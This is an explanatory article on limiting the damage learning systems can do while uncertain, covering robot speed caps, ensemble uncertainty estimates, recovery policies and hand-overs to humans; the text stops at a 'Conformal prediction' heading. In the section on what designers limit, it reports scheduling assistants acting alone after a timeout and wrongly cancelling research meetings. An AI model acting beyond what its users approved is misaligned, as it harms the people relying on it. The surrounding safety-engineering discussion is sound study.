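# Letting learning systems fail cheaply while their uncertainty is high

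## What does it mean to let a learning system fail cheaply?

A learning system is a machine or program that improves with experience, and some of that experience has to be mistakes. Letting it fail cheaply means limiting the damage a mistake can do while there is little reason to trust the system, and relaxing the limit as reasons accumulate. For example, a small robot learning to steer from camera images needs examples of collisions to predict which movements end in one. In an unfamiliar building the obvious source of examples is its own crashes, but a crash at full speed may wreck the robot before it has learned much. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017) had their robots crash at low speed first and speed up only where the collision predictions had become confident. Companies apply the same reasoning when they release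 AI products to a few users before the rest, as do developers when they let AI agents (programs that carry out a task through a series of their own actions) act alone on small matters before large ones.

### Probability and severity

The risk in an action depends on the probability *p* that it goes wrong and the loss *L* if it does. Their product *pL* is the expected loss, which is the average loss over many repetitions. Learning mostly reduces *p*, but nobody knows *p* early on. An engineer can often set *L* even then.

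A severity cap is a limit on the damage that one error can do. A robot's speed limit is one example. A 10 kg robot's energy on impact is ½*mv*², so it hits a wall with 20 joules at 2 m/s and with 1.25 joules at 0.5 m/s. If its builders have no idea how often it will crash, the expected impact energy per run at 2 m/s could be anything from 0 to 20 joules. At 0.5 m/s it cannot exceed 1.25 joules, even if every run ends in a crash. To guarantee the same limit on expected energy at 2 m/s, the builders would have to show that the robot crashes on no more than one run in sixteen, and showing that could require the very runs they are worried about.

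The cap can vary. A gate is a rule that sets what a system may do based on a measure of confidence in it, and the same arithmetic gives a simple one. Suppose the builders will accept an expected 0.2 joules per run. If the chance of a crash, *p*, is 1%, the robot may travel at 2 m/s. If *p* is 16%, the limit drops to 0.5 m/s. If the builders know nothing about *p*, they can safely assume *p* = 1 and limit the robot to 0.2 m/s. The permitted speed is proportional to 1/√*p*, so halving the speed offsets a fourfold rise in the chance of a crash.

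This arithmetic has two gaps. First, the cap applies to a single error, and errors add up. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes software assistants, each called Friday, that rescheduled meetings and ordered meals for a research group at the University of Southern California. One Friday delayed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, for a total of about four hours. Second, a cap on energy doesn't fully cap harm, because a robot moving at 0.5 m/s can still nudge a ladder with someone on it.

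### What designers limit

Speed and force are the most direct things to limit, because physics ties them to damage.

For software, the usual thing to cap is the freedom to act without approval. The system proposes an action and a person decides. Passing the decision to a person, or to a more capable system, is called a hand-over. It works as a cap only if the system can't make the error without the person's approval. In an early version of the Friday assistants, an agent that had handed a decision to its user would wait indefinitely for a reply, while the other people invited to the meeting sat in the room. The researchers added a five-minute time limit, after which the agent acted on its own. One Friday assistant then wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time ran out. Whatever the system does when no one replies must also do little harm if it is wrong. Postponing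 the meeting a little would have been a better fallback, meaning the safer behaviour that replaces the learned one when the gate closes.

A system's reach includes the money it can spend, the users it serves and the territory it operates in. A spending limit of $50 caps the loss on one purchase. Limiting the number of users matters because copies of the same software share the same faults, so a mistake that one copy makes is likely to turn up in all of them, perhaps on the same day. Restricting territory reduces both the number of accidents and the variety of situations the system meets.

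An autonomy level, a defined degree to which a system may act without a person's involvement, tends to combine several such limits. *Adjustable Autonomy for Human-Centered Autonomous Systems on Mars* (Dorais, Bonasso and colleagues, 1998), a NASA study for a crewed Mars base, lists four things the term can refer to: how complex the commands are, how many subsystems run automatically, when the system may override manual control, and how long it runs alone. A rover needs more autonomy to look for layering in a rock than to drive straight for 10 metres, and more to run for a year than for a day. These four things can vary independently. A rover could run for a year on trivial commands, so a single number for its level may not show which limit someone has lifted.

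### Where the confidence comes from

One source of confidence is the system's own uncertainty estimate, a number it computes for the current situation before acting. A common method is to train several models on different samples of the same data and measure how much their predictions differ. The other source is the operating record, the history of the system's successes and failures in real use. The estimate is immediate and specific, but it comes from the system whose competence is in doubt. The record is outside evidence, but it builds up slowly. Because it describes past situations, it is also less useful under distribution shift, when the situations the system meets differ from those it was trained or tested on.

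There are two kinds of uncertainty, and slow practice helps with only one of them. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. Someone who has just moved to a city doesn't know how long the bus to work usually takes, but a few weeks of commuting will remove most of that uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the world. Rolling a fair die a thousand more times would not reduce uncertainty about the next roll.

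Suppose four models each predict the chance that a robot will hit something around a certain corner. In one building, two of them give 5% and two give 95%. In another, all four give 50%. The average is 50% in both, but in the first building the models disagree, and some gentle driving would settle the matter. In the second they may agree because a door around the corner stands open half the time. No amount of driving will change that, so the cap has to stay on at that corner, or the robot needs a sensor that can detect the door earlier. (The sensor would turn chance into something knowable, so the line between the two kinds depends partly on what the system can observe.)

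A confidence signal can be well calibrated without discriminating well, and the reverse. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 80% of the days she gives an 80% chance of rain, and her other figures match in the same way. Discrimination is how well a score separates the cases that will go right from those that will go wrong. A greengrocer who taps melons has good discrimination if the ones he rates highest usually turn out sweet, even if he is right only 70% of the time when he says he is 90% sure. One standard measure of discrimination is how often a random case that went right has a higher score than a random case that went wrong, and guessing would achieve this half the time.

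A gate needs discrimination above all, and a forecaster can be calibrated without having any. Where it rains one day in five, a forecaster who announces a 20% chance every morning is perfectly calibrated but useless to anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella today. Similarly, the 10 kg robot might crash on 50 runs in 1,000 with a signal that reads 5% every time. Assume for simplicity that slowing down softens a crash but doesn't prevent it. A gate that allows 2 m/s whenever the reading is below 10% opens on every run, and the 50 crashes release 1,000 joules in total. A gate set at 2% never opens, so the robot always runs slowly and the total falls to 62.5 joules.

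Another signal could read 41% on 100 of the runs, 41 of which end in a crash, and 1% on the other 900, 9 of which do. It would be just as well calibrated as the signal that always reads 5%, but with the gate at 2%, the robot would do 900 runs at full speed and the total would be about 231 joules. If the readings were all double what they should be, the builders could correct them against the operating record or move the threshold. Neither fix would work for the signal that always reads 5%, because it doesn't distinguish one run from another.

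### Older versions of the idea

The argument for tolerating small errors predates learning machines. On 1 April 1979, days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky wrote a letter to the editor of *American Scientist*. In *Trial Without Error*, Wildavsky (1979) objected to the demand that nobody try a technology without a guarantee against mistakes. "Without error there is no learning", he wrote, and the steam engine would never have passed such a test. He distinguished anticipation, which prevents harms before they occur, from resilience, the capacity to overcome them afterwards, and wanted a balance because relying on resilience for everything would overload it. The letter is vaguer about how large an error a society should be willing to learn from, which is a difficult question for a reactor. In a later book, *Searching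 for Safety*, Wildavsky agreed that society should sometimes prevent large-scale harm, though he thought learning from error was usually the better strategy. In *Learning Through Failure*, the organisational researcher Sim Sitkin (1992) made size central and called his approach "the strategy of small losses". *Are you squandering your intelligent failures?* (McGrath, 2023) lists his criteria for an intelligent failure as careful planning, a genuinely uncertain outcome, modest scale, a quick response, and enough familiarity for the lesson to carry over to other parts of the business.

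Computer scientists developed a similar idea through work on delegation. In 1993 Robyn Kozierok and Pattie Maes, at the MIT Media Lab, described a meeting-scheduling assistant that learned from its user's behaviour and let the user delegate tasks gradually as trust grew. Agents of this type already had a gate, made of two thresholds that the user set. Above the "do-it" threshold the agent acted, between the two it made a suggestion, and below the "tell-me" threshold it did nothing. Scerri and colleagues review several hand-over rules from later work on adjustable autonomy, in which a system's autonomy level changes while it runs. One rule is to hand over whenever uncertainty is high, another is to hand over if a wrong decision could cause significant harm, and a third is to compare the expected value of handing over with that of acting alone. Roughly, the first depends on *p*, the second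 on *L*, and the third on both. Scerri and colleagues objected that all of these rules ignored the harm a hand-over could do to the rest of a team, and that they committed the agent to a single choice between waiting and acting. In their own model, the value of a decision made at time *t* is its expected quality minus the harm caused by waiting until *t*. The agent uses this to plan a sequence of moves, such as asking the user, postponing the meeting if no answer comes, and only then deciding alone.

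### Four conditions

For all its intuitive appeal, the approach depends on four conditions, and any of them can fail.

1. Severity can be capped. Some setting has to bound the harm itself. A budget does this for an agent that buys office supplies. It does nothing about an agent that emails a password to the wrong person.

2. The confidence signal tracks the chance of error. The Friday assistants learned from examples both what to do and when to do it without asking. One of them over-generalised from those examples and wrongly cancelled its user's meeting with a division director. Extra caution about when to act alone is little help if it rests on the same thin evidence as the action.

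3. Errors under the cap are recoverable. An irreversible error is one whose harm cannot be undone, so that the system cannot recover and learn from it. Small errors can be irreversible: an agent with access to just one file can delete the only copy. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that nearly all of learning theory assumes this problem away.

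4. Errors under the cap are informative about operation without it. Here the square law that made slow crashes cheap works against the robot. If it brakes at 2 m/s², it needs about 6 cm to stop from 0.5 m/s and a full metre to stop from 2 m/s. Slow crashes will teach it where the walls are, and may teach it to brake far too late. In a similar way, an agent that has only ever handled $50 payments has probably never met the kind of fraudster who goes after $50,000.

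If the cap bounds the harm and the errors under it are recoverable, the system is tolerably safe while the cap is on, even if its confidence signal is worthless. A good signal and informative errors matter when someone wants to lift the cap. Someone usually will, because a robot limited to 0.2 m/s takes ten times as long per trip as one that travels at 2 m/s, and an agent that needs approval for each step uses up the time it was supposed to save.

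## How does a robot tie its speed to its own uncertainty?

A robot can manage without a separate speed limit if it accounts for the risk of a crash whenever it chooses where to go. Kahn and colleagues built their drone and toy car this way. A planner scores many possible manoeuvres by how well each fits the task, such as flying forward at 1.6 m/s, and subtracts a penalty for the crash it might cause. The penalty rises with speed and with uncertainty, so slow manoeuvres score best in an unfamiliar spot. The scheme can fail if the uncertainty estimate is too low or too high, and much of the later work tries to correct one of these errors.

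### From a camera image to a speed

On the real robots, the planner worked in steps of half a second. At each one:

1. The camera supplies a small greyscale image, 16 by 16 pixels on the drone.
2. The planner lists its candidate manoeuvres. The drone had 190, all straight lines at various angles and speeds, and the car had 49 curves.
3. For each candidate, a neural network takes in the image and the planned controls, and outputs a raw score for a collision within the next second or two. The score can be any number. A large positive one means a crash is almost certain, and a large negative one means it is very unlikely.
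4. Many versions of the network do this, so each manoeuvre gets many raw scores. Their average is the mean and their standard deviation is the spread.
5. The planner multiplies the spread by a caution setting, λ, and adds it to the mean. The logistic function, *L*(*y*) = 1/(1 + e^−*y*), turns the sum into a cautious collision probability between 0 and 1.
6. The planner multiplies this probability by the square of the speed and by a fixed price, adds the cost of departing from the task, and picks the manoeuvre with the lowest total. The robot carries out only the first step of it before planning again.

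After each batch of runs, the researchers add the new data to the old, crashes included, and retrain the networks.

Suppose the mean raw score for a manoeuvre is −3 and λ is 1. With a spread of 0.2, the cautious probability is *L*(−2.8), or about 0.06. With a spread of 2, it is *L*(−1), or about 0.27. The mean alone would give 0.05 in both cases, so the entire difference comes from the disagreement.

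Suppose a robot chooses the speed *v* that minimizes the simplified objective (*v* − 1.6)² + 10*pv*², where *p* is the cautious probability. If *p* is fixed, that speed is 1.6/(1 + 10*p*), which is about 1.0 m/s when the networks agree and 0.4 m/s when they don't. A crash at the lower speed has less than a fifth of the energy. On the actual robots, the planned speed is one of the network's inputs, so going faster can raise *p* as well as the penalty attached to it.

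### Where the spread comes from

An ordinary network gives one answer without indicating how reliable it is. Engineers can train it to output a variance too, but Kahn and colleagues decided against this because that variance measures noise in the training data (aleatoric uncertainty) and may not rise for an unfamiliar image. A network that predicts failures directly has the same weakness, since it can classify a completely new kind of place as safe.

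They used bootstrapping instead. From a dataset of, say, 10,000 examples, the method draws 10,000 at random with replacement, so some examples appear several times and about 37% are missing. It trains a network on that sample from random starting weights, then repeats the process for each additional network. The networks' scores agree where the robot has plenty of similar experience, because every network was trained on some of it. When there is little such experience, each score depends heavily on which examples were drawn and on the starting weights, so the spread of the scores estimates epistemic uncertainty.

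Each extra network takes computing time. The simulated drone had 50, but the real robots had to react quickly and could run only five, and the spread of predictions from so few networks is often an inaccurate measure of uncertainty. Kahn and colleagues therefore added dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's units each time it runs. Engineers normally use dropout only in training. If they leave it on afterwards, repeated runs on the same image give different answers, as though they came from slightly different networks. Dropout takes little computing time, but it tends to understate the uncertainty.

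The order of operations in step 5 matters because the logistic function is nearly flat at both ends. Suppose two networks give raw scores of −10 and −6. As probabilities these are 0.005% and 0.25%, a difference of less than 0.25 percentage points. Scores of −2 and 2, which are just as far apart, become 12% and 88%. Misreading the first pair is more dangerous, because both networks favour "no collision" and only the gap between their scores suggests that the prediction is unreliable. With λ set to 3, adding three times the spread to that pair's mean score before applying the logistic function gives *L*(−8 + 6), or 12%. Adding three times the spread of the probabilities afterwards would give only 0.5%.

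### Tests on two drones and a toy car

In simulation, a drone had to fly forward at 0.5 m/s past a cylinder with a radius of 20 cm. Kahn and colleagues ran each experiment five times, with 20 rounds of 20 flights per run. With λ at zero, the drone ended up close to its target speed but had fast crashes while learning. Higher values of λ led to fewer and slower crashes but also slowed the learning, and at the highest values the drone never reached its target.

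Raising the collision penalty while ignoring uncertainty did not make training safer, likely because the penalty is scaled by the predicted chance of a crash. When the network wrongly predicts a chance near zero, the scaled penalty is tiny for almost any penalty setting.

The real drone, a Parrot Bebop 2, had to get around one obstacle with a target speed of 1.6 m/s. It began with data from six flights by a human pilot, two of which ended in crashes. It then trained for five rounds, flying five times from each of four starting positions in every round. The researchers repeated the experiment five times for each setting. With λ at 2, the drone had substantially fewer collisions than with λ at zero, especially at higher speeds. The pilot took over whenever a crash looked imminent, and each takeover counted as a collision, so the counts depend partly on the pilot's judgement. With λ at 2, the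 drone also took longer to approach its target speed and performed worse at the end.

The one-tenth-scale model car had no human demonstrations and no one to rescue it. It hit obstacles at whatever speed it was going, and switches on its front recorded the impacts. After about 15 minutes of driving, both the cautious and the ordinary version completed almost 70% of their runs without a collision. The cautious version had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 m/s during training than the ordinary one and reached a similar speed. That figure comes from only two runs per setting, so the difference could be luck.

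### Careful, or just slow?

Slower crashes alone don't prove that the uncertainty estimate is any good. A robot that added a random amount of uncertainty to every manoeuvre would also drive more slowly and hit things more gently.

Kahn and colleagues tested for this in simulation by replacing the spread with a constant. The formula still pushed the drone towards low speeds, but regardless of how familiar its surroundings were. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 did not improve safety and made the drone worse at its task. A constant of 100 made training much safer but greatly reduced performance. With the real spread, moderate settings reduced fast crashes and still let the drone fly at a reasonable speed. The spread must therefore have carried some information about which manoeuvres were risky.

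A constant of 100 is so much larger than any ordinary raw score that the planner rates every manoeuvre as a certain crash, whether the path leads into the cylinder or around it. The researchers tried nothing between 10 and 100, and a value of 20 or 30 might have been a stronger baseline. They also ran this control only in simulation, where the drone had 50 networks. The real robots had five, with less dropout, so their results don't show how much of the benefit came from simply going slower.

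### Too little doubt

Kahn and colleagues wrote that their approach depends strongly on accurate uncertainty estimates. If the estimates are too low, the robot can crash at full speed in places where it should have slowed down.

Richter, Vega-Brown and Roy (2015), in *Bayesian Learning for Safe High-Speed Navigation in Unknown Environments*, had a small car fall back on a conventional rule when it lacked relevant experience. Under that rule, the car never goes too fast to stop within the space its sensors have already mapped. The rule is safe but slow. In one of their examples, the car had to brake from 4 m/s to 1 m/s before a blind corner, whereas a planner with experience of many hallways could predict that the corridor would continue and take the corner at 6 m/s.

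Their planner estimates the chance of a crash from the share of similar training cases that ended in one, giving more weight to closer matches. It then adds five imaginary cases that encode the stopping rule. These put the chance of a crash at zero if the car has room to stop, and above zero otherwise. Suppose the car is going too fast to stop and four of the five imaginary cases are crashes. If the planner has 100 similar real cases, two of them crashes, its estimate is (2 + 4)/(100 + 5), or about 6%. If it has none, the estimate is 80%. The rule has less influence the more similar cases the planner has, so no one has to set a point for switching between the rule and the data.

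In simulated hallways like those in its training data, the planner drove about 80% faster than the conventional one without crashing. Richter and colleagues then tested it on 25 maps in which hallways led into forest, which it had not been trained on. It reached the goal every time with the imaginary cases but only 12% of the time without them.

In those crashes, the planner had no relevant data and no rule, so it put the chance of a crash at 50% for every action. Its penalty for a crash was the same at any speed, so slowing down did not reduce the expected penalty, and the robot accelerated to full speed among the trees. A penalty that grows with speed gives some protection even when the predictions are useless. In the simplified cost formula above, where the penalty grows with the square of the speed, the same 50% estimate would hold the robot to about 0.27 m/s.

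On the real car, the method cut the time for a cluttered laboratory course from 23.7 seconds to 11.5. In a university building, where the car reached 8.2 m/s on one run, the open areas were unlike anything in the training data, so the stopping rule took over. This fallback requires a safe rule that engineers already know and a laser scanner that can measure free space. Kahn and colleagues wanted to avoid a hand-designed safety controller, and their robots had only cameras.

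Legged robots can become overconfident because of how engineers train them. A common method first trains a "teacher" controller in simulation with perfect knowledge of the terrain, then trains a "student" with realistic, noisy sensors to copy it. Because the teacher always knows the terrain, the student never learns to hesitate. Brunner, Miki and colleagues (2024), in *Learning a Risk-Averse Locomotion Policy from Uncertainty Estimates*, gave the student an uncertainty estimate built from several networks with dropout and from predicted sensor noise, then trained it further by trial and error on simulated ground that included places it could not cross. Without a hand-written speed rule, the controller learned to walk more slowly near uncertain ground, take smaller steps, and sometimes back away.

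In one of Brunner and colleagues' simulations, a robot approaches a pit that its sensors can't see. The controller predicts flat ground ahead with or without the uncertainty estimate, but the estimate indicates that this prediction is unreliable. On a real four-legged ANYmal, the controller did not step off a box when the robot couldn't see the ground beyond the edge. When the researchers taped over the front camera, the robot didn't walk forward until its side cameras had covered the area. These were demonstrations, without counts of successes and failures. The estimate adds the two kinds of uncertainty together, so it doesn't show whether a second look would help. The robot stops rather than turning to look, which Brunner and colleagues leave for future work.

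Pedestrians are harder, because something can be new to a person without being new to the networks. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates*, Lütjens, Everett and How (2018) extended the method of Kahn and colleagues to simulated moving obstacles. They deliberately left out the speed term, since slowing down isn't always safe (on a motorway, for example), and had the robot steer away from uncertain regions. Corrupting the robot's observations in four ways raised its uncertainty from 0.36 to between 0.82 and 2.41 on their scale. The robot collided less than one that ignored uncertainty in three of the four cases, but not when observations randomly went missing, even though its uncertainty rose about fivefold in that case.

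When Lütjens and colleagues trained the robot among agents that make way for others and tested it among agents that don't, its uncertainty barely rose. They suggest that the new agents may have been too similar to those in training, since they mostly move in straight lines as distant cooperative agents do, or that dropout gave overconfident estimates. Another possible cause is that they measured the spread of the probabilities themselves, which the flat ends of the logistic function can shrink. A robot that set its speed by this measure would have barely slowed down among people who don't step aside.

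Some hazards are missing from the networks' inputs. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) notes that a missing quantity looks like irreducible noise to a robot's learned model of the world. In *Aero-VPA*, Lee (2026) scaled down the commanded velocity of a drone in simulated forests when five predictors disagreed. But the drone's camera covered only 73 degrees, and for 26% to 36% of decisions it had no valid view in the direction it was about to move. One trained version crashed on 72% of 180 missions. Adding a separate safety layer that remembered obstacles after they left the camera's view cut this to 22%, but the share of missions that ran out of time rose from 3% to 23%.

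### Too much doubt

A robot that overestimates its uncertainty becomes "perpetually scared", as Kahn and colleagues put it, and never performs as well as it could. They thought this might explain the real drone's disappointing final performance. They also suggested that the planner might have settled on a poor strategy, since nothing in the method makes it search for a better one.

These two problems can make each other worse. A drone that has only flown slowly has no examples of fast flight, so its networks' predictions may disagree for any fast manoeuvre. That disagreement keeps the drone slow, so it never collects those examples. More data would reduce this uncertainty, but another hundred slow flights may not provide the right kind.

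Lütjens and colleagues broke the loop by changing the penalty on uncertainty during training. The penalty started negative, which pushed the robot towards actions with uncertain outcomes, and rose later. In a difficult test with an obstacle close to the starting point, 80% of runs with a constant penalty ended in a collision, and fewer did with the rising penalty. The approach suits a simulator, where crashes do no damage. On a physical robot, it would encourage the boldest behaviour when the robot's uncertainty was highest.

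In *RACER*, Stachowicz and Levine (2024) had a one-tenth-scale car learn to drive fast off-road by trial and error. Several networks each predicted a full range of outcomes for an action, and the car's controller was trained to improve the average of the worst ones, such as the worst tenth. If even one network predicts a rollover, that average drops sharply, while the overall average may hardly change. The system also learned its own speed limit. The limit started low, and training raised it only while the networks predicted with confidence that the worst outcomes just above it were acceptable. Each small increase then produced data from slightly faster driving, which could support the next increase.

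On a real course, the car failed twice during training, compared with four times for an earlier system that didn't consider safety while learning. None of its failures happened above 2 m/s, compared with two for the earlier system, and the car ended up faster, at 3.32 m/s compared with 2.92. These counts are very small, so the simulations, with five runs of 250,000 steps for each method, are stronger evidence. On flat ground, the simulated car rolled over 69 times on average, compared with 287 for a standard learning algorithm. It rolled over 108 times without the moving speed limit and 122 times without the treatment of epistemic uncertainty. Both parts helped, but about three quarters of the improvement over the standard algorithm remained when Stachowicz and Levine removed the epistemic part, so much of the safety seems to have come from paying attention to bad outcomes in general.

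This cautious car ended up faster than one trained with the standard algorithm, at 6.8 m/s against 5.9 m/s in the same simulation. Stachowicz and Levine suggest that networks trained on fewer crashes waste less of their capacity on modelling them. But performance fell steeply when the controller was too cautious and considered only the worst 5% of outcomes or fewer. The method also needs some actions that are safe from the start, such as driving slowly, and it reduced failures but did not eliminate them.

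*SALON* (Sivaprakasam, Triest and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to a full-size all-terrain vehicle that learns from the roughness of its own ride. For each patch of ground ahead, the vehicle predicts how fast it could go before the ride exceeded a roughness limit chosen by the user. It also estimates the variance of that prediction and uses both to set a cautious speed limit. A vehicle with no high-speed experience is unlikely to predict that high speed is fine, so it could keep driving slowly and never learn otherwise. The researchers therefore made the level of caution adjust automatically. If the vehicle is driving near its speed limit and the ride is much smoother than the user allows, the speed limit rises slightly, and if the ride is too rough, it falls.

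They compared this with four other methods over five laps of an off-road course, with a safety driver who intervened to prevent damage. HDIF aimed for a constant speed. GANav classified the terrain and gave each type a hand-tuned speed. A geometric method went faster on flatter ground, and Velociraptor had learned costs and speeds in advance from far more data. The speeds below are averages of the five laps.

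| Method | Interventions in five laps | Average speed (m/s) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adaptive speed limits, stricter roughness limit | 3 | 3.6 |
| Adaptive speed limits, looser roughness limit | 4 | 4.4 |
| Velociraptor | 4 | 4.8 |
| HDIF | 19 | 4.0 |
| GANav | 22 | 3.6 |
| Geometric method | 23 | 4.7 |

GANav drove at the same average speed as the stricter version of the adaptive method but needed seven times as many interventions. This comparison is a rough real-world counterpart to the constant-penalty control, and it suggests that the adaptive method didn't reduce interventions merely by driving slowly. It can't show that responding to uncertainty caused the reduction, because the two methods also recognise terrain differently. Velociraptor needed as many interventions as the looser version but drove faster, so a large store of earlier data was a good substitute for learning on the spot.

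A vehicle can learn that gravel is rougher than grass by driving over both, but it can't safely learn about trees that way. Sivaprakasam and colleagues had a person mark one example of a tree as something to avoid, and the vehicle treated ground that looked unfamiliar as impassable.

*Task-Conditioned Uncertainty Costmaps for Legged Locomotion* (2026) describes networks that predict where a robot's feet will land, with a separate input that affects only the uncertainty. Each estimate uses 60 predictions, 20 dropout runs from each of three networks. In *TravSUITE* (2026), an all-terrain vehicle drove a course of about 1.4 km through snow, vegetation and man-made obstacles. A more risk-averse setting made the vehicle slower but reduced the number of interventions, the same trade-off seen with the 2017 drone.

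Gibson, Vlahov and colleagues (2026), in *Multistep Belief Space Dynamics Learning For Risk-Aware Control*, question whether a robot should slow down just because it is uncertain. An earlier version of their full-size off-road vehicle had hand-set speed limits based on how close and how dense the hazards were. These limits were hard to tune and too conservative, partly because they took little account of direction, and a tree beside the vehicle is less of a problem than one in front of it. Penalising uncertainty directly was also hard to tune. At high speed a vehicle's future position is always quite uncertain, which does no harm in an open field.

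The planner that Gibson and colleagues built instead calculates how the uncertainty affects the risk of harms such as hitting an obstacle or rolling over, and slows the vehicle only where these become likely. They found that it drove faster and more safely than the version with hand-set limits. The uncertainty in their model is mainly aleatoric, so the vehicle won't speed up just because it has driven more. What the robot predicts also matters when the uncertainty is epistemic. The networks of Kahn and colleagues predict collisions, so their disagreement already relates to the harm. If they predicted what the camera will see next, their disagreement could slow the robot down for an unfamiliar poster on the wall.

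## What can a robot do besides slow down?

If a robot arm is pressing a plug against its socket at the wrong angle, pressing more slowly won't get the plug in. The arm has to back away and line up again, or someone has to tell it what to do. Researchers have given learning robots both options. Switching to a fallback, such as backing away, takes milliseconds, but it only helps if the fallback is safer than the behaviour it replaces. Asking for help can settle questions that moving cautiously can't, such as which of two bowls the user meant, but it requires a person who answers and a robot that can safely wait.

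### Learning to retreat

Engineers wrote the fallback in Richter and colleagues' car, its stopping rule, by hand. In *Recovery RL*, Thananjayan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) had robots learn their fallback instead. They trained two policies (rules for choosing actions), a task policy aimed only at finishing the job and a recovery policy aimed only at getting away from danger. A separate network, the safety critic, estimates the chance that a proposed action will lead to a violation, such as a collision or a toppled block. If the estimate is above a threshold, the robot follows the recovery policy instead of the task policy.

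The critic needs examples of failure before the robot starts practising, so the researchers staged some, for instance by steering the robot straight at the nearest obstacle. They then tested the method on a surgical robot that had to move its tip to within 2 mm of a target without touching obstacles. The method achieved about three times as many successes per violation as the next best one.

This protects the robot only if the critic is right and the recovery policy lowers the risk. Thananjeyan and colleagues found that in most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when the remaining violations happened. The robot had switched to it too late, or the policy was too weak to prevent the violation. They considered this encouraging because the same signal could be used to call a person instead where a good recovery policy is hard to learn.

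When the recovery policy takes over, the robot records the outcome as if the task policy's action had caused it. Without this relabelling, the task policy rarely succeeded, since it could keep proposing the same unsafe move without connecting it to the result. With relabelling, the task policy learns that some moves lead to a retreat, but its training data seldom includes the crashes that retreating prevents. It may therefore be unsafe if someone switches the recovery policy off.

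### Adding a test for uncertainty

A critic that has never seen a particular failure may give it a low risk. Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, therefore added a second test to the gate. Their main experiment used a real robot arm, which went through this loop ten times a second:

1. The task policy proposes an action based on two camera images and the arm's position, speed and contact forces.
2. The safety critic outputs the risk of a future violation and its epistemic uncertainty about that risk. (It is an evidential network, a type that produces both numbers in one pass, though researchers dispute what the second number measures.)
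3. If both numbers are below their thresholds, the robot carries out the action.
4. If either number reaches its threshold, the recovery policy chooses the action instead.
5. The task policy regains control as soon as one of its proposals passes both tests.

The recovery policy learned from 200 recordings of a person steering the arm by remote control from near failure back to safety. It learned in advance because practising on the real robot could cause the damage that recovery should prevent.

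To set the thresholds, Shithil and Liu collected 50 successful and 50 failed runs. They tried various pairs of thresholds and kept the one that best separated safe actions from unsafe ones without accepting or rejecting nearly everything. The thresholds then stayed fixed during learning. Moving both by 20% changed the final success rate by less than 5% on the real robot, so the exact values weren't critical. But the method needs dozens of failures before the robot's own practice begins.

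The arm had to pick up a USB connector and insert it into a slot on a computer's motherboard without pressing too hard or entering forbidden areas. Each method had three separate three-hour training sessions, each followed by 50 test runs. The table shows the averages.

| When the recovery policy takes over | Unsafe events per session | Final success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 56 | 71% |
| High risk, according to a standard critic | 35 | 68% |
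| High risk, according to the new critic | 32 | 66% |
| High risk or high uncertainty, according to the new critic | 15 | 83% |

The risk test alone prevented many unsafe events but didn't improve the final result. Adding the uncertainty test cut the remaining events by about half and raised final success by 17 percentage points. All three versions with a fallback used the same recovery policy, so the improvement came from when that policy took over. Three sessions per method is a small sample, but the counts varied by only four or five events between sessions, so luck probably doesn't explain a gap of 17.

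Part of the benefit could have come from retreating more often, since a second test can only add retreats. A stricter threshold on risk alone would have been a useful comparison. There were still 15 unsafe events in three hours, or one every 12 minutes.

In simulation the gains were smaller. When the robot had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three, the uncertainty test reduced unsafe events from 234 to 154 and raised success from 77% to 81%. When it had to carry a nut to a peg, unsafe events fell only from 360 to 310, and success rose from 63% to 67%. The critic was also weakest on the nut task. After the researchers shifted the nut and the peg, it flagged only 48% of the runs that ended in a violation, and a fallback can't help with failures that aren't flagged.

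Shithil and Liu state that their method does not formally guarantee zero violations, because both the critic and the recovery policy learned from limited data. Another weakness is that the switching rule tests only the task policy's proposals, not the recovery policy's. When the critic is uncertain because a place is unfamiliar, the recovery policy may not have learned from relevant examples either. Engineers can avoid this problem by writing a stopping rule by hand, if they know one that works.

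### Choosing the right response

A fallback can also do harm by addressing the wrong problem. In *TRIAGE*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) disturbed a simulated robot arm in two ways. They added noise to its sensors, which they treated as aleatoric uncertainty, and they changed its physics, such as the friction, which they treated as epistemic uncertainty. The right response to noise is to measure again, while the right response to changed physics is to move more gently, which they did by reducing every command by 30%.

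With both disturbances present, the arm succeeded 80% of the time if each alarm triggered only its own response. If either alarm triggered both responses, it succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 45% for an arm that didn't respond. But in every condition the researchers tried where only the physics had changed, the arm that always used both responses did worse than the arm that didn't respond.

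The measuring step was idealised. The simulator drew five new readings around the arm's true state and averaged them, while a real robot would have to filter the noisy readings it already has. Better measurements also can't resolve every kind of uncertainty. If a user asks for "the bowl" and there are two, only the user knows which one they meant.

### Asking a teacher

In *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy*, Chernova and Veloso (2014) describe a simulated car that learned to drive on a busy highway. The car travelled at a fixed 60 mph among cars doing 20 to 40 mph, and could only stay in its lane or move one lane left or right. It acted alone if it passed two tests, and otherwise asked its teacher for a demonstration, which became a new training example.

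The first test was whether the situation was close to one the teacher had demonstrated, meaning within three times the average distance between neighbouring examples. The second was whether the car was more confident in its chosen action than it had been, on average, in its past mistakes of the same type. Confidence alone would not be enough, because a classifier can be most confident in the middle of a ring of examples, where it has none.

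The teacher could also correct mistakes after they happened. With corrections alone, the car needed 547 demonstrations and had 278 collisions during training. Letting it also ask for help raised the number of demonstrations to 703 and reduced the collisions to 188. Both versions then drove the test road without a collision. The experiment had a single teacher, who was one of the researchers.

A car that learned only by asking for help received 504 demonstrations but still spent 1.9% of its test drive in contact with other cars, because it made these mistakes confidently and so didn't ask. For a car that also received corrections, they made up 73% of the last 100 demonstrations. As a system improves, more of its remaining errors may be ones it makes with high confidence, and someone has to be watching to catch those.

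A robot can also stay uncertain about some situations no matter how often the teacher answers. When an obstacle can be passed on either side, a teacher may go left one day and right the next. These examples conflict, so the robot's confidence stays low and it keeps asking, even though either direction would work.

### Conformal prediction

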